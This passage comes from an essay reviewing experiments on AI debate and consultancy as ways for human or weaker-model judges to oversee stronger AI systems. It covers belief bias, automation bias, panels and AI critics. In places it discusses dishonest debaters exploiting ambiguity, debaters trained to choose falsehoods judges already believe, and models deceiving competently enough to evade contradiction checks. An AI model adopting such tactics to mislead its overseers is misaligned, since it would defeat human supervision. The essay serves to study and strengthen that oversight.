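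But in open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate when the first debater had chosen the right answer and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Imagine an adviser who is right 88 per cent of the time and a judge who always agrees. The judge is right 88 per cent of the time, but there is no truth advantage, because false answers succeed as often as true ones. Now imagine a debate judge who accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones. This judge's accuracy is

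0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.864,

which is slightly lower. Yet a right answer now wins 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 40 per cent, so training would favour the truth.

Someone who wants a correct answer today might therefore prefer open consultancy, while a developer who wants to train a more honest system might prefer debate. Assigned consultancy is useful for measuring how easily a liar can fool the judge, but it gives a poor estimate of what developers would lose by not using debate.

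### When the judge can see the whole problem

Advanced AI systems may know facts that people don't, and they may also reason better about facts that everyone can see. The reading experiments test only the first advantage. To test the second, researchers have mostly used weaker AI models in place of human judges.

Before the 2024 experiment on QuALITY, the same researchers had GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard tests, with another copy of GPT-4 as judge. On nine of the ten tests, the judge did worse with debate than without it. GPT-4's debates also didn't help Claude 2, a weaker model, when it was the judge.

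Kenton and colleagues ran a larger comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying ability judged. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than assigned consultancy across the tasks. The harder test was whether it beat letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, it did for all but the weakest judge, although judges did better still if they could read the text themselves. On text questions where the judge had all the information, the results were mixed:

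- GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, also did worse.

The researchers examined 12 debates on a logic task that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In those cases the second premise failed, because the judge did not recognise the flaw even after the opponent had pointed it out. On another task, about common misconceptions, six of 12 failures involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer.

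*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. In its version of debate, one copy of a stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge saw each one in full. The baseline was open consultancy, which has a proposer but no critic.

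Most solutions in such an experiment may be correct, so a judge who accepts everything can look accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a score called macro-F1. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of the solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 per cent of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41 per cent.

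The researchers tested five pairs of models. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and had no significant effect in the other two. One of the three gains fell to about seven points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The improvement came mainly from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant did not match the effect of a critic.

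Two conditions held in the successful pairs but not in the others: the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In one unsuccessful pair, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 82 per cent of those from consultancy, but in 31 per cent of those with a critic. The judge seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of doing its own work, even though the critic was no better at the task.

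With only five pairs, this is still a hypothesis. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the result. The critic's first statement provided almost all of the benefit, and further replies had no measurable benefit. The experiments therefore give little evidence on whether a judge can follow a dispute through many rounds to a single step, as the theoretical versions of debate require. They also measured only verdicts on existing models, not the effects of training.

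### From model judges to people

Model judges are cheap enough for experiments with thousands of debates, but they can differ sharply from people. The 2024 experiment on QuALITY tested both on the same 47 questions, with these percentages of correct answers:

| What the judge saw | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

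People learned much more from a consultant than the models did, so debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller for people. The models were overconfident, and people were too cautious. Models also favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers also slightly preferred longer arguments, so this difference is partly one of degree. Human and model judges also seem to find different debaters persuasive. Model judges rated Claude 2.1 well above GPT-3.5, but human judges were about equally accurate with either debater.

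These differences could make model judges look better or worse than people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges did poorly partly because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates. If so, people might have benefited more from the same debates. But a model can work through a program's code every time it judges one, while many people could not do this at all and others might get bored of repeating it.

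When the judge is a person, the first of Elasky and colleagues' two conditions may therefore be easier to meet than the second. An AI critic will often be better than a layperson at telling good code from bad, which satisfies the first. But a person who cannot read code can check the critic's objection only if it comes in a form they can test, such as an input that makes the program crash.

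## Judges who already hold a view

The reading experiments used fiction, so judges rarely favoured either answer before the debate. People who supervise AI systems on medicine or policy will often already have an opinion, and belief bias could lead them to keep it whatever the debaters say. The first half of the third premise is that such judges still follow the better argument. Two studies have tested this with people, one on contested subjects and one on technologies that few participants knew much about.

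### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). The paper's figures changed between versions, so the main results here are from the latest, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

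For the COVID-19 part, the researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68, half of them sceptics. They counted people as sceptics if they thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Participants each judged several claims, such as that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19. For each claim, they said whether they thought it was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds with AI advisers, and then answered again.

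In consultancy, the researchers assigned one copy of GPT-4o to argue that the claim was true or that it was false. In debate, two copies argued opposite sides and replied to each other. In both formats, GPT-4o could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. The judges could not read these pages themselves.

Rahman and colleagues found that people judging COVID-19 and climate claims were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, the advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics. These average about 10, so the advantage on the climate claims was presumably nearer 4.

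Mainstream judges gained more from debate than sceptics did, mainly because they had done worse with a consultant. The published figures imply that mainstream judges were right about 56 per cent of the time in consultancy and 71 per cent in debate, while sceptics were right about 64 and 69 per cent of the time. The two groups were almost equally accurate after a debate, and the difference between their gains was not statistically significant, so the results do not show that debate works best on people who are already well informed.

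One likely reason sceptics did as well as everyone else is that many of the claims had little to do with the beliefs that defined the groups. One claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, and another was that flight led bats to evolve protection against viruses. Someone who distrusts vaccines has no particular reason to favour or reject either. The study is therefore better evidence that debate helps people with a sceptical outlook than that it overcomes a firm belief about the disputed claim.

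The comparison with consultancy has another weakness. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 participants to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised, and probably more careful. However, their initial judgements were no better. Before hearing any advice, judges had a Brier score of 0.272 in debate and 0.266 in consultancy, both slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always giving 50% odds. The score improved to 0.231 after debate and worsened to 0.335 after consultancy. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though people chosen for their engagement may benefit more from debate than others would.

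Rahman and colleagues also replaced the people with AI judges. Some were copies of GPT-4o given a persona, which described a real participant's age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges chose correctly up to 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for GPT-4o without a persona. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI.

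They seem to be poor stand-ins for people, though. When the researchers gave AI judges the same claims and debates that people had judged, the judges with personas agreed with the person 66 per cent of the time, and those without personas 68 per cent. Suppose a person is right 70.1 per cent of the time, a model is right 78.5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. They will still agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is

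0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 0.61,

or 61 per cent of the time. Actual agreement was only slightly higher. The personas went with better verdicts, but the models did not make many of the same mistakes as the people they were imitating. An experiment with such judges can't reveal much about which arguments would fool those people.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar technologies

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 paper by Carro, Mester and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to choosing questions. Carro and colleagues wanted questions with clear answers on which people would have a weak view. On politically charged questions, people have strong views and it can be hard to establish who is right. The team chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, exascale supercomputers and images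 of black holes.

For each development, they wrote two general statements, one true and one false, and ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that people have built them, and the false one is that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. One narrower question is about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false answer is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic commercial flight was not viable. Anyone who thinks such aircraft never worked will find the false answer more natural. People's general and specific beliefs matched about two thirds of the time.

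Participants first chose between the general statements, and the researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong choices roughly equal. Participants then answered one narrower question, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate on that question and answered again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each writing three statements of at most 100 words. Each copy had to argue from its side's general statement, so in the supersonic debate one side cited Concorde's commercial flights, while the other argued that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. Participants had no source to consult and no verified quotations.

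Of the 507 people in the study, 92 only read a debate and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which was statistically significant even after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Another 80 questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within the range of chance.

### How many judges debate corrected

The debate group's accuracy started below 50 per cent, so some of the improvement could have come from people changing their answers at random. If everyone had chosen their final answer by tossing a coin, accuracy would have risen by almost nine points.

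But only 23 of the 92 people changed their answers, 19 from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, for a net gain of 15 people, or 16 percentage points. Since 54 of the 92 had started out wrong, a random 23 would have included about 13 or 14 people who started out wrong and nine or ten who started out right. If they had all switched, the net gain would have been about four people, or four points. Random switching therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the improvement.

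The final figure of 57.6 per cent means that 53 of the 92 judges gave correct verdicts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 47 to 67 per cent. The experiment shows that debate improved these judges' answers, but because the interval includes 50 per cent, we can't be sure from this group alone that they ended up doing better than chance.

Two more groups help settle the matter. Like the 92, their members each read a debate and answered alone, but they then discussed the question with others. The table shows numbers of people, not percentages.

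| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 157 | 190 | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |

The debate groups combined rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. The confidence interval for the second figure is roughly 53 to 64 per cent, entirely above 50. Since the combined group started close to 50 per cent, random switching can't account for much of the ten-point gain. This gain is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect than the 16-point gain in the first group, which seems to have started low by chance.

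About 42 per cent of people in consultancy switched answers, compared with 26 per cent of those who read a debate. But fewer than half of the switches in consultancy were towards the truth, compared with 70 per cent in debate. This is what one would expect if people tend to go along with a lone adviser, since the consultants were wrong as often as right. Final accuracy was 58.6 per cent in debate and 48.8 per cent in consultancy, but this difference is less certain, because with only 80 people in consultancy it could be due to chance.

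### People who began with the wrong general belief

People who started with the right general belief did much better than people who started with the wrong one, which the averages don't show. In the three debate groups combined, accuracy rose from 65 to 70 per cent among people with the right belief and from 28 to 44 per cent among people with the wrong one. Debate helped the mistaken people more, partly because they had more room to improve, but most of them still gave the wrong answer afterwards. Carro and colleagues report that accuracy in this group never exceeded 48 per cent in any arrangement they tried.

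For training, this matters more than the overall average. Let w be the share of judges who hold the wrong general belief. If the combined figures held elsewhere, accuracy after debate would be

0.70(1 − w) + 0.44w = 0.70 − 0.26w,

which falls below 50 per cent when w is more than about 0.77. The truth would win most debates on questions where opinion is divided, and lose most of them where more than three quarters of judges share the same misconception. Those exact numbers deserve little weight. The 44 per cent rests on 143 people, and its confidence interval just reaches 50. Still, a developer who recruited judges at random would face this problem on any question where almost everyone is wrong, and averaging over more questions would hide it.

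Correcting a single answer is also less useful if the judge still holds the belief behind it. To test whether the effect carried over to other questions, the researchers had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one about the same technology. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People answered 58.4 per cent of the new questions correctly, compared with 50.6 per cent of the questions they had answered before the debate.

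Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because this is almost the same accuracy as when people answered the question they had seen debated. But neither the improvement nor the difference from 50 per cent was statistically significant. The interval for the gap between the two groups, from 15 points worse to 13 points better, is too wide to show that they performed alike. Some transfer would be unsurprising anyway, because the rules required the honest debater to argue from the true general statement. A judge who believed that Concorde carried passengers had therefore learned something relevant to every question about supersonic aircraft.

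The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them, so some may be labelled wrongly. One statement the study treated as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but that depends on what counts as an organ. If a judge had good reason to reject it, the study still counted the rejection as an error.

### Confidence, votes and discussion

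Among people who had read debates, more confident verdicts were more often right. In a combined sample, 61.3 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 75 and 75 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28 per cent of verdicts met the higher threshold, so developers who used only those would have to discard most of the verdicts they had paid for. Debate also seemed to help people more if they had been unsure beforehand, by about four points, though the difference could easily be chance.

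Judges' confidence did not indicate whether the procedure had worked. It rose on average from 57 to 73 in consultancy, where accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 in the group that only read a debate. A developer who compared methods by judges' confidence would have chosen consultancy. Confidence also did not reliably identify people with mistaken beliefs. In the consultancy and debate-only groups, those with the wrong general belief ended up slightly more confident than those with the right one, but the reverse was true in the other debate groups.

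To test whether several judges would do better than one, the researchers then grouped existing judges who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and combined their individual verdicts. Under majority voting, the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the highest accuracy of any arrangement of human judges in the study.

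The advantage of weighting by confidence amounts to two panels out of 72, and it existed before the debate. Some of the panels' success also seems to come from who happened to be on them. Individually, the 216 people on the panels gained 13 percentage points from debate. Assuming nobody sat on more than one panel, the 108 people not on a panel gained less than five.

Weighted voting also helped mainly where judges were already inclined to be right. After the debate, 86 per cent of panels in which most judges held the right general belief chose the true answer, compared with 70 per cent of individuals with that belief. Where most judges held the wrong belief, 44 per cent of panels chose the true answer, the same share as among individuals with that belief.

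Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one arrangement, the 127 people in the second row of the table talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other, 105 people each exchanged short messages with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and confidence again rose by five points.

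These results look very different from those of the Wason task, where discussion turned a small minority of correct answers into a large majority. There, one person can show the others why a card matters, but a participant who thinks that Concorde was a commercial airliner can only assert this. The others have also already heard both debaters discuss it.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models as judges. Without an assigned belief, most commercial models answered more than 84 per cent of the questions correctly before any debate, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop was not quite statistically significant, and the other three models' accuracy hardly changed.

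The researchers then wrote beliefs about each technology into the models' instructions to imitate people with mistaken views. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after debate, with the combined human figures for comparison.

| Judge | Right belief, before | Right belief, after | Wrong belief, before | Wrong belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91 | 93 | 13 | 8 |
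| GPT-5.2 | 86 | 99 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 95 | 18 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 100 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| People | 65 | 70 | 28 | 44 |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards their starting beliefs. This would look like biased assimilation in a person, but the models may simply have been following instructions. They were told to answer from an assigned point of view and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and models may have resolved this conflict in different ways. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent when its starting belief was right and rose from 11 to 21 per cent when it was wrong, as if the model deferred to the adviser regardless of its belief.

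Three small open models did worse. Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any of them, and Gemma's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent even without an assigned belief. Their verdicts depended heavily on which argument came first. When Gemma's instructions gave it the correct belief, it was right 72 per cent of the time if it read the true side first, but only 20 per cent if it read the true side second.

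Panels of models did not do much better. Increasing their size from three judges to seven did not reliably change accuracy, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered it from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels without that requirement, judges often gave in to the majority. A judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26 per cent of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 18 per cent of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 per cent. However, these panels also had varied personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of diversity.

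In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, the models with personas did better than people. Carro and colleagues think their instructions may have overridden the models' knowledge more strongly. A model told to play a vaccine sceptic can still use what it knows about bats, but a model told to believe that supersonic airliners never existed can't use the fact it needs. Neither model resembles a person who has believed something for years and is unsure why.

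### How the two studies fit together

Both studies found that people were more accurate after hearing two opposing advisers than after hearing one, although the difference was uncertain in the 2026 study. Both also found that people who heard only one adviser were more confident than their accuracy justified.

The two studies are compatible with debate helping judges with right and wrong initial beliefs about equally. They appear to disagree because people with mainstream beliefs benefited more in the COVID-19 study, while people who started out wrong benefited more in the 2026 study. But the studies measured the benefit differently. The 15.2 and 4.7 points in the COVID-19 study compare debate with consultancy, while the larger gains of mistaken judges in the 2026 study compare the same people before and after. In the 2026 study, final accuracy was higher in the debate-only group than in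 the consultancy group by about 12 points for people with the right general belief and 10 for people with the wrong one. With fewer than 50 people in each of these groups, the gap between 12 and 10 points is too small to be meaningful.

Neither study severely tests the third premise. The COVID-19 study had people with firm beliefs, but many of its claims had little to do with those beliefs. In the 2026 study, the general belief was closely connected to the question, but few people are likely to have cared much whether exascale computers exist. A more severe test would use judges with a strong conviction about the exact point in dispute, such as committed opponents of vaccines who have to decide whether a particular vaccine is safe. Belief bias should be strongest in such cases, but experimenters would also have the most trouble finding an answer that both sides accept as correct.

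The debaters in both studies were existing models that had never trained on these judges' verdicts. In the COVID-19 study, two AI models classified the debaters' tactics as mostly appeals to conflicting evidence, with hardly any attempts to build rapport or appeal to emotion. Carro and colleagues recorded what the judges believed but did not tell the debaters, and chose the false answers in advance. They acknowledge that their results therefore describe average performance, not how judges would fare against the worst falsehoods a debater could find. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts could choose falsehoods that most of its judges already believed.

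The closest test of this used AI judges. In the COVID-19 study, judge accuracy was 78.5 per cent when the debaters knew the judge's persona, including its beliefs about the virus, and 77.3 per cent when they did not. This is mildly reassuring, but both debaters had the information, and neither had been given a chance to learn which ways of using it win debates.

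## Judges who know that the machine is usually right

Judges with no opinion on a question may still expect the machine to be right, because people who supervise an advanced AI system will normally know that it is right most of the time. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Many studies have examined this bias in people who use automated systems, but few have examined it in people whose job is to supervise AI. The third premise depends on these supervisors following the better argument even when it goes against the machine.

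### When relying on the machine makes sense

Trusting a machine is not a bias in itself. Someone who can't tell which of two answers is right, but knows that a model gets such questions right 95 per cent of the time, is justified in relying on it. This may be the best policy for a person who only wants an answer, but it is useless as supervision, because the judge rewards right and wrong answers equally.

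But a judge who overrules the model can easily make things worse. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right on a share m of them. The judge overrules a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then

m(1 − r) + (1 − m)w,

which is higher than m, the accuracy of always deferring, only if

w / r > m / (1 − m).

To be more accurate than the model alone, a judge has to be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one if the model is right 75 per cent of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95 per cent of the time.

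So a judge who always defers provides no supervision, and one who overrules a better-informed model will usually lower accuracy. This is less of a problem for training, which needs only a truth advantage, meaning here that w is larger than r. Even then, it matters which right answers the judge overrules, because if people mostly overrule answers that surprise them, the system will learn to avoid giving such answers.

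### People chatting with a model

The most encouraging early result came from the 2022 trial of sandwiching by Bowman and colleagues. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, and five others answered QuALITY questions with only five minutes per story. They could question a language model however they liked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

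| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, best result | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |

These figures cover only four people per task. The researchers left out one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84 and 89 per cent), because the trial needed people who knew less than the model. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which the supervisor of a superhuman system could not do, though their scores hardly improved. When the four participants' combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was still wrong on 19 per cent of exam questions and 12 per cent of story questions.

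Participants thought cross-examining the model had helped. They asked it for specific facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest a simpler explanation for the exam results: people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. In the original transcripts, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. People probably talk for longer about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless.

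Still, the simple strategy could account for the whole improvement. Each exam question had four options. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, an accuracy of 57 per cent means that they knew about 43 per cent of the answers. If they then deferred on everything else to a model that is right a share m of the time, their accuracy would be

0.43 + 0.57m.

That comes to 75 per cent if the model is right 57 per cent of the time, as this one was when asked directly, and 81 per cent if it is right 66 per cent of the time. The calculation is generous because it assumes that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on those they can. But people scored 75 per cent, so cross-examination may have added little.

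The strategy helps less as models improve. Its advantage over the model alone is 0.43(1 − m), where m is the model's accuracy, so it falls from 18 percentage points when the model is right 57 per cent of the time to two points at 95 per cent. The advantage disappears if the model correctly answers every question that the person can. The strategy also leaves the model unchecked on the questions where people defer to it.

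Participants could not have known the answers to the story questions in advance, however. For these questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success. Participants said they had used the model to find passages they could check in the story. This fits the evidence from debates about the same stories, where judges relied heavily on verified quotations.

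### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people would know few of the answers. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each of a question's two possible answers, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. The researchers told them that the assistant was right most of the time but not always, and taught them the cross-examination techniques from the 2022 trial. Each person's four questions included exactly three that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

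Participants started at 55 per cent and ended at 71 per cent, significantly below the model's own 75 per cent, so they would have done better by asking the model once and copying its answer.

However, participants did not defer blindly, since on average they moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The average shift in each case would leave someone who began undecided 82 per cent sure of a right answer and 69 per cent sure of a wrong one. Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, or 37.5 per cent. Their overall accuracy implies that they answered incorrectly on about 103 of the 576 questions it got right, or 18 per cent. They were about twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one, but needed to be three times as likely to match the model's accuracy.

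These numbers are more encouraging for training, because people endorsed right answers about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. That would favour the truth if the pattern held across all kinds of question. But it is unclear how much of the difference came from good judgement. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, people had learned nothing useful, broken the rules, already known the answer or, it seems, chosen it by mistake. In the remaining 40, people had caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceived competently or held a consistent false belief.

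Before chatting, half of the participants also read an argument the model had written for each answer, a setup similar to a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read them were significantly more accurate on questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with AI judges, but those judges also made more mistakes when the model was right, which did not happen here.

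The same people were worse calibrated, even though the method made them more sceptical. This is probably because the others trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, that trust might have made the others' calibration worse.

### Searching for mistakes online

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. The researchers then ran a second experiment under much better conditions, hiring 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, in the same four fields, for $17.50 a question. Participants gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, revised their probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; 36 of the 48 were right.

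Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. If the answer was a translation into Lojban, one question might be what a particular word meant. The questions made no difference overall. Participants were right 73 per cent of the time with them and 74 per cent without them. Among the first 67 participants, those with the questions did slightly but statistically significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second group, who also had clearer instructions and earned $15 for each right answer.

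This may be partly because the suggested questions were poor. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that only 39 per cent of those questions would steer a layperson towards the truth.

Ten other people answered the questions with a search engine and no AI. They too were right 73 per cent of the time. Two scored about 90 and 88 per cent, better than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 58 per cent or less. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answer made anyone less accurate. But in this experiment, judges with GPT-4's answer and 20 minutes of research did no better than GPT-4 alone, and apparently no better than people who had only the 20 minutes of research.

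Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper for the AI conference AAAI, includes some participants' explanations. One had found nothing that specifically disputed the answer and concluded that it must be right. Another had not understood the legal question and chose GPT-4's answer "as more often than not, AI is correct".

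The second participant's reasoning is justified reliance, and would be right three times in four. The first participant's reasoning is also partly justified, because finding no problem is a reason to trust an answer more if a search would probably have exposed a wrong one. But people who weigh evidence well should on average become less confident in wrong answers as they learn more, and these participants became more confident. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants took confirmation of any part of GPT-4's explanation as support for its conclusion. Another possible explanation is that the material a layperson could find online was misleading, since there were only 12 wrong answers, all in specialised fields.

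These results concern a person and a single adviser, but a debate judge may also know or guess which side the model would take if asked directly. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. Their example is a judge deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The judge may have seen the model be right about nearly everything else, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. Developers can hide which answer the model gave before the debate, but that would not help in a case like this, because everyone already knows what the model claims.

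Recchia and colleagues say that their experiments reveal little about stronger methods, such as multi-round debates. But they knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a frontier model, where the model advising the judge chooses which answer to defend.

### Teams of people and AI in other fields

Their participants' failure to beat the model is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

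On average, combinations of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

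Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments on different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a problem for scalable oversight, where the AI is by definition better at the task than the people judging it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 paper on deciding whether two photographs show the same face, likewise notes that people with AI help did not outperform the AI alone in any of the earlier studies it reviews.

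The meta-analysis does not settle the question, for two reasons. The overall loss was no longer clear in the most recent experiments, from 2022 and 2023, and most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. When people saw AI explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both, it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

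No experiment in the set varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. If the effect is real, judges could practise on questions with known answers. But what they learned might not carry over to harder questions, where the model could make different mistakes.

People and AI systems do better together when nobody has to decide whether to trust the machine. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements by a statistical rule does produce gains. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because the two made different mistakes. Combining judgements still helps only if the people know something that the models don't.

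### Help from an AI critic

An assistant can also point out possible mistakes and leave the verdict to the person. This is the first step of recursive reward modelling. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested it at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of longer texts. Some summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. People found these flaws 27 per cent of the time without help and 45 per cent of the time when they could see up to eight criticisms written by a model.

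The people who wrote the misleading summaries then judged whether each criticism was valid. The valid share was almost the same with help (71 per cent) as without (73 per cent). But people with help made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones. The published averages imply about 0.4 per summary with help and 0.2 without. People edited only 15 per cent of the model's criticisms that they used, so some of the invalid ones may have come straight from the model.

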